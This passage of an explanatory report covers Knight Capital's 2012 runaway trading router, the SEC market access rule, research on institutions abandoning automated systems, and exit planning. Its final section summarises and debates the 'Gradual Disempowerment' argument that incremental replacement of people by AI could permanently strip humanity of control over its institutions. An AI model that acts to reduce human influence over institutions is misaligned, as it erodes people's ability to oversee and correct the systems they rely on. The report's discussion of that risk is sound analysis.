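| Price cap of 9.5% above or below the market | It did not apply to these 212 orders, which arrived before the market opened |
| Automated emails | Staff did not treat them as alerts |
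| $2 million limit on an internal account | Exceeding it did not block any orders |
| Risk monitoring screen | It relied on people noticing a problem and could not stop orders |

The first warning came at 8:01 a.m. Some customers' orders for early trading caused an internal system to generate emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Power Peg was a function that Knight had abandoned nine years earlier. Knight's staff received 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

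Once trading began, the unwanted shares collected in the 33 Account, an internal account that temporarily held trades Knight's systems could not match to the unfilled part of a customer's order. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account, but exceeding it did not automatically stop trading. The firm's positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second that morning, so an automatic stop at the limit would have acted almost at once. Even a limit of $100 million, loose enough to avoid interrupting ordinary business, would have ended the trading in under a minute.

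Senior staff saw a large position building up in the account when the market opened. But the monitoring screen sent no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so staff had to know them already. It also fell behind when trading was heavy, which made its figures inaccurate. The account mixed trades from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones were coming from.

One of Knight's trading groups already had strategies that shut down automatically when their profits or losses passed a limit. The router had no similar control, and no control that compared the orders leaving it with those that had entered it.

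Knight had also had a warning in October 2011. After a weekend disaster drill, one of its trading desks mistakenly used the test data to quote prices on Monday morning, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system and added an item to the drill's checklist, but did not consider whether other systems could also send wrong orders. Similarly, its compliance reviews listed the firm's existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but did not check whether any were missing.

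The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the episode. Feeding the emails into the firm's monitoring could also have prevented it. Both measures would have been inexpensive, but they would have depended on someone doing the check or reading the message properly. An automatic limit on the router's output would have worked even if no one had done either.

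### How removing the new code made it worse

Knight had no procedure for an incident like this, so it relied mainly on its technology staff to find the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempt to fix it, they uninstalled the new code from the seven servers that had received it.

This put the old version, including Power Peg, back on those servers. Orders carrying the flag were still arriving, so Power Peg started running on those seven servers as well.

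The new programme had changed both the software and the orders, and uninstalling the code reversed only the change to the software. Undoing the latest change is a sensible first response to many software failures because the earlier version was working the day before, but Knight's old version had worked only because no order was using the flag.

Reverting to an earlier version is therefore safe only if the firm knows what it contains and has tested it on the inputs it will now receive. Knight could have run the old software on a computer disconnected from the market and sent it one order with the flag set. The router would have kept sending orders after the customer's order was filled, and staff would have known not to reinstall that version. Deleting Power Peg in 2003 would have removed the danger.

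The same problem can arise with a score. The two versions of Epic's sepsis model need different thresholds, so a hospital that went back to the first version would also have to restore its old threshold.

Disconnecting the router would have been safer than changing its code, because staff could have done it without first understanding the fault. The SEC found that they lacked clear guidance on when to disconnect it. Customers would still have needed someone to carry out their orders, but other brokers could do this, and the router normally handled only around 1% of US share trading. Knight told some clients that morning to send their orders elsewhere, according to Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital Trading Malfunction Spooks Trading On New York Stock Exchange* (2012).

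### Which trades stood

The New York Stock Exchange found irregular trading in 148 stocks but cancelled trades in only six. In those six, it cancelled only trades at least 30% above or below the day's opening price, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Glitch prompts NYSE to cancel some trades in six firms’ shares* (2012). For the stock WZE, it cancelled trades at $4.68 or more, so someone who sold shares to Knight at $4.67 kept the money.

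Knight wanted to cancel more trades, but the SEC held to the rules it had approved after the 2010 crash, according to a Wall Street Journal article cited in Better Markets' *Please Tell the Regulators That There Was A Wall St Created Financial* (2012). Financial Planning's *Schapiro* reports that Mary Schapiro, still the SEC's chair, said there was no good reason to "socialize the losses" from Knight's mistakes. As in 2010, cancelling more trades would also have hurt the people on the other side.

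The decision left most of the cost with the firm that could have prevented the error. Brokers therefore have a much stronger reason to check their software than employers have to check their screening tools, since a wrongly rejected applicant bears the loss. Schapiro said other trading firms had started asking what would happen to them in a similar failure.

Other investors also bore some of the losses. The SEC found that the price swings gave some investors worse prices and others better ones. Someone who paid 8% above a share's earlier price because Knight's buying had pushed it up had no right to cancel the trade. Knight Capital Group (2012) stated that the erroneous orders had not harmed its clients, but most people trading in those stocks were not its clients.

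### What became of the firm

Knight's share price fell 32% on the day of the error and another 63% the next day, to $2.58. The loss also drove away customers and trading partners, and Knight might not have been able to keep operating without new money. On 6 August, investors led by the investment bank Jefferies agreed to provide $400 million. In return, they received preferred stock convertible into about 267 million ordinary shares, according to Knight Capital Group (2012). That works out at about $1.50 a share, and the deal greatly reduced existing shareholders' stake in the company.

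In September, chief executive Tom Joyce told a conference that failures in a firm's own operations were a bigger threat than regulation, and that Knight would appoint a new risk officer (Los Angeles Times, *Knight Capital CEO expects new rules to avoid trading glitches*, 2012). In July 2013, Knight combined with another trading firm, GETCO, to form KCG Holdings.

### What the market access rule requires

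The SEC had adopted a rule in November 2010 that was meant to prevent this kind of failure. Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, applies to brokers that trade directly on exchanges or give customers access to them. When adopting it, the SEC (2010) gave the example of a faulty algorithm sending 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If staff took two minutes to notice, the algorithm would have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

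Under the rule, a broker must:

- block orders that would take the firm or a customer past a preset capital or credit limit;
- block orders that appear wrong because of their price or size, or because they duplicate others;
- keep direct and exclusive control of these checks, with limited exceptions;
- review at least once a year how well the checks work;
- have its chief executive certify every year that they comply.

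The checks must run before an order reaches the market. This requirement ended "naked" access, in which some brokers let customers trade under the broker's name without checks on their orders. A screen that only displays completed trades, like Knight's, does not meet it.

Knight had been subject to the rule for more than a year when its router failed. Its chief executive signed the annual certificate in March 2012, after eight senior employees signed similar statements. The certificate said that Knight had "processes" to comply, not that its controls complied. The SEC treated the wording as an unintentional drafting error but still counted it as a violation. Correct wording would not have helped much, because all nine people believed that the firm was complying.

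In October 2013, Knight agreed to pay $12 million and hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The SEC (2013) said this was the first case brought under the rule. The penalty was small compared with the trading loss of about $10 million a minute. In *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, the law firm WilmerHale advised other brokers to check their controls against the SEC's findings, including whether they could halt a system that was behaving abnormally.

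### Enforcement up to 2026

The rule requires "reasonably designed" controls but lets each broker choose its own limits. This makes sense, because a limit that suits a small broker could stop a large one from trading. But a broker can also have every required check and set the limits so high that they rarely stop anything.

Law360's *10 Years On, SEC's Market Access Rule* (2021) criticises the SEC for giving firms so little formal guidance that they had to learn the standards from enforcement cases. It puts total fines over the rule's first decade at about $80 million, less than a fifth of what Knight lost in one morning.

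The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers, was still finding similar faults in 2026. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* lists firms that set unreasonable limits, left some order types out of their checks, or relied on vendors' controls without understanding them. Some lacked adequate procedures for restoring a limit after raising it temporarily, a problem similar to the one with Citigroup's pandemic setting.

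Such faults can last for years. The exchange Nasdaq Texas fined TD Securities (USA) $85,000 for weak controls at the firm and at Cowen, a broker that had merged into it. The violations ran from November 2021 to April 2026, according to FX News Group's *Nasdaq Texas fines TD Securities (USA) LLC for alleged rule violations*. One check limited orders to 500% of a stock's average daily trading volume. On its own, that check would have allowed an order for 5 million shares of a stock that usually traded 1 million a day. The firm later cut the limit to 30%.

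Until July 2025, Cowen also had no proper system for recording and reviewing traders' overrides of soft warnings. FindKnowDo's *Broker-Dealer Settles Nasdaq Texas Charges for Market-Access Control Failures* reports that Cowen had settled with four regulatory bodies over the volume limit and the overrides in September 2023. It had told them it had fixed the problems or was fixing them, but it had not fixed them. A regulator that accepts such an assurance needs to test the controls afterwards, for instance by asking the firm to send an oversized order through a test system.

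The rule's main duties have not changed since 2010. The SEC's *Proposed Collection; Comment Request; Extension* (2025) estimates that they apply to about 500 brokers and that each broker spends 160 hours of staff time and $20,500 on hardware and software a year to comply. The total is about $92,000 per firm, roughly the amount Knight lost every half second.

Knight's failure also led the SEC to speed up work on a separate rule about the reliability of systems at exchanges and other market centres, according to *How the Knight Algo-Glitch Might Impact You* (2012). That work produced Regulation SCI (Systems Compliance and Integrity). In April 2023, the SEC proposed extending the regulation to a broader range of important market participants. It withdrew the proposal in June 2025, along with 13 others (Proskauer, *SEC Withdraws Fourteen Rule Proposals*).

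## What studies of abandoned algorithms show about removal

Knight's staff had minutes to decide which software to remove. Employers, hospitals and public agencies usually have months or years, but researchers have found few documented cases of institutions abandoning an automated system. In those cases, switching the software off was often easier than finding another way to do the work, and the institutions rarely reviewed the decisions the software had already made.

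### Which withdrawals researchers can see

In *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024), Johnson, Moharana and colleagues studied 40 campaigns against harmful algorithms in fields such as hiring, healthcare, benefits and policing. They built a timeline of each from news reports, court papers and other public documents. Organisations had abandoned 24 of the systems and were still using the other 16. The researchers picked cases with enough documentation to study, and they counted a product as abandoned even if only one of its customers had dropped it, so the results don't mean that 60% of such campaigns succeed.

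Most of the owners who abandoned a system did so by choice. Court cases took much longer than voluntary withdrawals, often years. In Idaho, an algorithm cut people's home care budgets, and their lawyers spent 2,000 hours on the case and more than $40,000 on experts to win a settlement. Owners abandoned consumer products fastest because users, unlike most rejected job applicants, could see what the software did and complain.

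*Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022), a study by Cardiff University's Data Justice Lab, looked only at governments. It found 61 systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled, 31 of them after putting them into use. The most common factor was the agency's own doubt about whether the system worked, which contributed to 31 of the 61 decisions. Criticism from campaigners and community groups contributed to 26, media investigations to 24 and legal action to 19. More than half were systems in policing and law, while two were in finance, one was in health and none was in hiring.

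In the newest of these studies, *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) searched a public database of AI incidents and found that 91 of its 2,109 entries, about 4%, described an abandoned system. In 77 of those cases, the system was already in use. Ethical concerns such as bias or privacy contributed to 81 of the decisions to abandon a system, while a lack of money, expertise or computing power contributed to only four.

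Chappidi and Singh then asked people who build or manage AI systems why they had dropped projects, and the reasons were very different. Technical problems contributed to 11 of the 12 abandoned projects, a lack of resources to six, and ethical concerns to three. The survey had only 28 usable responses, and many of the projects had ended before anyone used them. Public databases may record scandals but miss systems that people quietly dropped because they cost too much or didn't work, which would explain the difference.

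In *The AI tools that health systems retired in '25*, published by Becker's Hospital Review, hospital executives describe several tools they quietly withdrew. Baptist Health South Florida dropped a tool meant to direct patients to the right kind of care. Fewer than 100 patients a month used it, and in 90% of cases it suggested urgent or emergency care when better options were available. John Muir Health in California, by contrast, kept pilots despite their poor adoption and disappointing results, because the vendors were still making improvements.

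An institution that tracks its models carefully may still not count failed models as retired. *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment* (Liao, Adelaine and colleagues, 2022) reports ten deployments and two retirements at UW Health in Wisconsin. One retired model predicted crowded days in an emergency department, and became unnecessary once the hospital increased its regular staffing. The hospital's definition of retirement excludes models removed for errors or poor performance. Its oversight committee also acknowledges that it may not know about algorithms inside larger products, so it cannot decide whether to withdraw them.

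The three studies of abandonment also overlap. Johnson and colleagues searched the same incident database that Chappidi and Singh used, and some cases, such as the police software PredPol, also appear in the Cardiff study. The studies' agreement that publicity matters is weaker evidence than it seems, both because of this overlap and because the researchers found the cases through publicity.

### Amazon's recruiting tool

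Amazon's experimental recruiting tool is the best-known hiring algorithm to be withdrawn, and withdrawing it was unusually easy. Between 2014 and 2017, the company developed software that rated applicants from one to five stars, based on ten years of its own hiring. Most of the people it had hired were men, and the software learned to mark down résumés containing the word "women's" and graduates of two women's colleges. Amazon ended the project after concluding that it could not reliably correct the bias.

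According to *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026), Amazon's recruiters looked at the algorithm's ratings but did not rely on them alone. They were still assessing candidates themselves, so Amazon did not have to rebuild its hiring process when it abandoned the algorithm. An employer that has let software sort its applications for five years would find that software much harder to remove.

After the withdrawal, Amazon kept a reduced version of the algorithm in limited use into 2018 and never published a review. Nobody outside the company knows whether three years of seeing the ratings changed how its recruiters judged applicants.

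### What makes an embedded system hard to remove

Removing a system can disrupt other procedures that depend on its output, which Johnson and colleagues call a "domino effect". A stand-alone chatbot can go offline without stopping anything else, but an algorithm that assesses people's need for home care also determines how much care the state pays for. When courts ruled such algorithms illegal, officials had to quickly devise a new process and train people to carry it out. Old scores can also stay in people's files, where staff or a later model may treat them as facts. Frimpong calls this "data debris", but bases the argument on general research about organisations rather than measurements of how often it happens.

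Contracts can also make a system hard to leave. Indiana automated its welfare applications, and thousands of people were left without food stamps, health coverage or other benefits. The system did not work as promised, but the vendor still expected the state to honour the contract, and Redden and colleagues report a long and expensive court battle between the two. FMOL Health, a Louisiana hospital group, left its contract for a billing tool more easily. The tool proved far more complex than the vendor had said, and FMOL Health ended the contract before the tool went live.

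The vendor often controls the model as well. *Machine unlearning* is a set of methods for removing the influence of particular data, such as one hospital's faulty records, from a trained model. *Machine unlearning as a governance imperative for clinical AI* points out that a hospital cannot do this to a model that runs on the vendor's computers, because it has no access to the model's internal settings. The hospital can only ask for evidence that the vendor has done it.

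Sometimes the vendor withdraws the model before the deployer is ready. *When the Model Retires* (2026) reports that OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models but as little as two weeks for previews, and that Anthropic promises at least 60 days for publicly released models. An employer whose résumé screen relied on one of these models might have two months to test a replacement and choose new thresholds.

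Leaving one vendor can increase dependence on another. Hospitals are dropping separate AI suppliers as Epic adds similar tools to its record system, according to HFMA's *Why hospitals and health systems are trimming vendors from their AI roster* (2026). They have fewer contracts to manage, but a hospital that later wants to stop using an Epic tool may have no other supplier.

The people who used to do the work may also have left. In May 2023, news broke that the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, had fired its helpline staff after they decided to unionise. It planned to direct callers to a chatbot called Tessa. Five days later, an activist posted screenshots of Tessa giving advice that could trigger an eating disorder, such as counting calories. The charity announced two days later that it would shut Tessa down, but it had already dismissed the people who could have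 answered the calls. There is less evidence that staff who stay lose their skills, as the colonoscopy studies showed.

An agency can return to human decisions even after a large failure. After its software wrongly accused thousands of people of fraud, Michigan's unemployment agency went back to having people assess suspected fraud, and a 2017 state law required this.

Restoring an earlier process also requires a record of it. The Idaho settlement guaranteed people their original home care budgets, which was possible because the state knew what those budgets had been. In Arkansas, nobody could explain to one person why an algorithm had cut their hours of care. Knight discovered that reinstalling old software isn't enough if nobody remembers what it does. A deployer therefore needs to save the old procedure, thresholds and staffing levels before it introduces a screen, and then keep each version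 of the model and a log of its decisions.

Legal risk gives institutions a reason to withdraw a system without saying why. Few of the owners studied by Johnson and colleagues publicly explained their decision. In American federal courts, plaintiffs generally can't use a later repair as proof of fault, but a public admission that the old system was wrong could still help them. Reopening past decisions may cost even more. Arkansas paid $460,000 to three people whose care the algorithm had severely cut, while hundreds of others got nothing. Paying 300 more people the same average amount would have cost $46 million.

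In most cases, organisations that withdrew a system already in use did not reconsider its past decisions. Johnson and colleagues found no sign that employers rescreened rejected résumés or that agencies reopened closed child welfare investigations. The main exception is Britain's 2020 school exam grades. After protests, exam boards withdrew all the grades an algorithm had assigned and used teachers' assessments instead. They could do this quickly because teachers had already submitted a grade for every student.

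Redress can take years even when a government accepts responsibility. A Dutch parliamentary inquiry found that the tax authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families of childcare benefit fraud, partly by using a risk-scoring algorithm. The cabinet resigned in January 2021. According to Frimpong, government reports from that year showed that fewer than half of the recognised victims had received payments.

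### Reading 100,000 applications without a screen

Suppose an employer that receives 100,000 applications a year stops using its automated screen. If each application takes six minutes to read, reading them all takes 10,000 hours. A full-time employee works about 1,800 hours a year, so the employer needs between five and six people who do nothing else. If applications triple, it needs about 17.

These averages are based on applications arriving evenly through the year. If half arrive in an eight-week season, when each person can read for about 300 hours, the employer needs three times as many readers.

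| Applications a year | Reading time | Staff needed if applications arrive evenly | Staff needed in the busy season |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10,000 hours | 5.6 | 17 |
| 300,000 | 30,000 hours | 17 | 50 |

A tripling of applications per hire is realistic. Recruiters now process about 291 applications per hire, up from about 100 in early 2021, according to figures from the recruiting firm Ashby reported by Axios (2026). At six minutes each, reading them would take 29 hours per hire instead of 10. Partly because of AI tools, applications through LinkedIn rose by more than 45% in a year and averaged 11,000 a minute in June 2025 (Fortune, 2025).

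These figures don't show how much of the increase AI caused, since applications per hire also rise when employers hire fewer people. SAP, which sells recruiting software, found that the number of applicants per early-career opening had doubled since 2021, and attributes part of the increase to the economy. Josh Millet, who runs the testing company Criteria, told Fortune (2026) that AI tools were largely responsible for the surge, and that hiring teams were spending more time on applications and learning less from each one. Criteria sells an alternative to résumés, so it benefits from that view. The view is still plausible, because six minutes may no longer be enough to tell résumés apart if AI has polished most of them.

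An employer that installed an automated screen in 2021 could therefore be unable to go back to manual screening even if it kept its old recruiters. To keep that option, it would need to update its fallback plan as applications grew, even if the screen was working well.

As a fallback, the employer could read a random 20,000 of the 100,000 applications, which would take 2,000 hours, or a little more than one person's year. This would miss many good applicants, but every application would have the same chance of being read, and the same people would not lose out every time they applied. Closing a vacancy after a fixed number of applications would save as much time, but it would favour people who apply quickly, including those who use software to do it.

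### Exit plans and deletion orders

Finance has the clearest rules on preparing to leave a supplier. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied to banks, insurers, investment firms and trading venues since January 2025. If a technology supplier supports a critical or important function, the firm must document an exit plan, test it and review it periodically. The plan must identify alternatives and set out how the firm would recover its data and move the service to another supplier or bring it in-house. The contract must also include an adequate transition period.

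A bank that rented its lending model from a supplier could therefore need a plan for operating without that supplier. But these exit rules don't cover a model that the bank built and runs itself, even if its staff can no longer assess a loan without it. The plan is meant to keep the bank and its services running, so it doesn't have to include reopening loan applications that the model wrongly refused.

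American regulators have sometimes gone further and ordered a company to destroy a model. In 2021, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, reached a settlement that required the photo app Everalbum to delete facial recognition models it had trained on users' photos. In 2023, the FTC banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years. Rite Aid's system for identifying suspected shoplifters had wrongly flagged customers. The company had to delete the images and any algorithms built from them, and tell its suppliers to do the same.

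When a customer stops using an algorithm, the vendor often keeps selling it elsewhere. A month after the Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol, its maker renamed itself Geolitica. Another police technology company later acquired some of Geolitica's intellectual property and still maintains versions of its software. A deletion order prevents this, but it doesn't provide a replacement. Rite Aid could run its shops without facial recognition, but patients might be at risk if a hospital suddenly lost a model its nurses relied on.

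Hiring has no real equivalent of the EU's exit plans. New York City's law and the newer state laws regulate how employers use software, but not how they would manage without it. California's civil rights rules help a little by requiring employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years. Someone could use those records to rescreen applicants if a system turned out to be faulty.

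American hospitals must have contingency plans for losing access to electronic patient records, and these plans prepare staff for an outage after which the same system comes back. When a hospital permanently withdraws a faulty model, the record system keeps running, but staff need a new way to do one task within it. Hospitals can pause a model quickly. The University of Michigan, for example, switched off its sepsis alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported that there were too many, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*. Replacing a model takes longer, as hospitals' slow switch to the newer sepsis model showed.

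UW Health's committee voluntarily plans for decommissioning as part of each model's life cycle. The *Public Health Responsible AI Capability (PH-RAIC) Framework*, which has no legal force, proposes that public health agencies also plan for decommissioning, including how to transfer data and inform the people concerned.

### Can many small replacements add up?

One employer that regrets replacing its recruiters can hire new ones, but if every employer has replaced them, there may be few experienced recruiters left to hire. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues, much more broadly, that many small replacements of people by AI could eventually leave humanity with little influence over its own institutions.

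The argument starts from the idea that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI becomes cheaper or better at a task, competition pushes each institution to use it, even if its managers would prefer that everyone held back. Institutions that need people less have less reason to respond when people object, strike or leave. These losses of influence can reinforce one another. For example, companies that grow rich with few workers can use their money to influence the laws that might have restrained them.

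This could happen without a hostile AI system or a sudden breakthrough. Kulveit and colleagues think it could end in an existential catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. They say preventing it would take extensive regulation, international coordination and more research.

The cases of hard-to-remove systems support the early steps of this argument. Institutions do adopt software for sensible local reasons and then lose the ability to work without it. The later steps have much less support, because the people who lost influence in these cases mostly lost it to other people. Insurance managers allegedly told staff to keep stays close to the software's predictions, and lenders chose which applicants their rules would reject. Those managers could still have changed the system. For the argument to hold, they would also have to lose that power, or be unable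 to use it without losing too much business to competitors.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this scenario and a similar one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh for assuming that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people gradually lose influence. Scandals, lawsuits and bans can interrupt that process, and the 61 cancelled government systems are examples. Public resistance might also grow as more people were harmed, which would make a smooth decline in their influence less likely.

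Supporters of the argument could reply that the interruptions came late and were often temporary. Australia's automated debt notices continued for nearly four years despite critical reviews and media coverage. Chappidi and Singh excluded many cases from their count because the system had returned, sometimes in another city or with one feature removed. Many practitioners they surveyed also expected their organisations to resume abandoned projects.

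The number of withdrawals can't settle the dispute, because it has to be compared with the number of new systems. A government that cancels one system and adopts ten more has become more dependent on automation. The more useful measure would be how many institutions could still do the work without automation, but the studies of abandonment did not collect that data.
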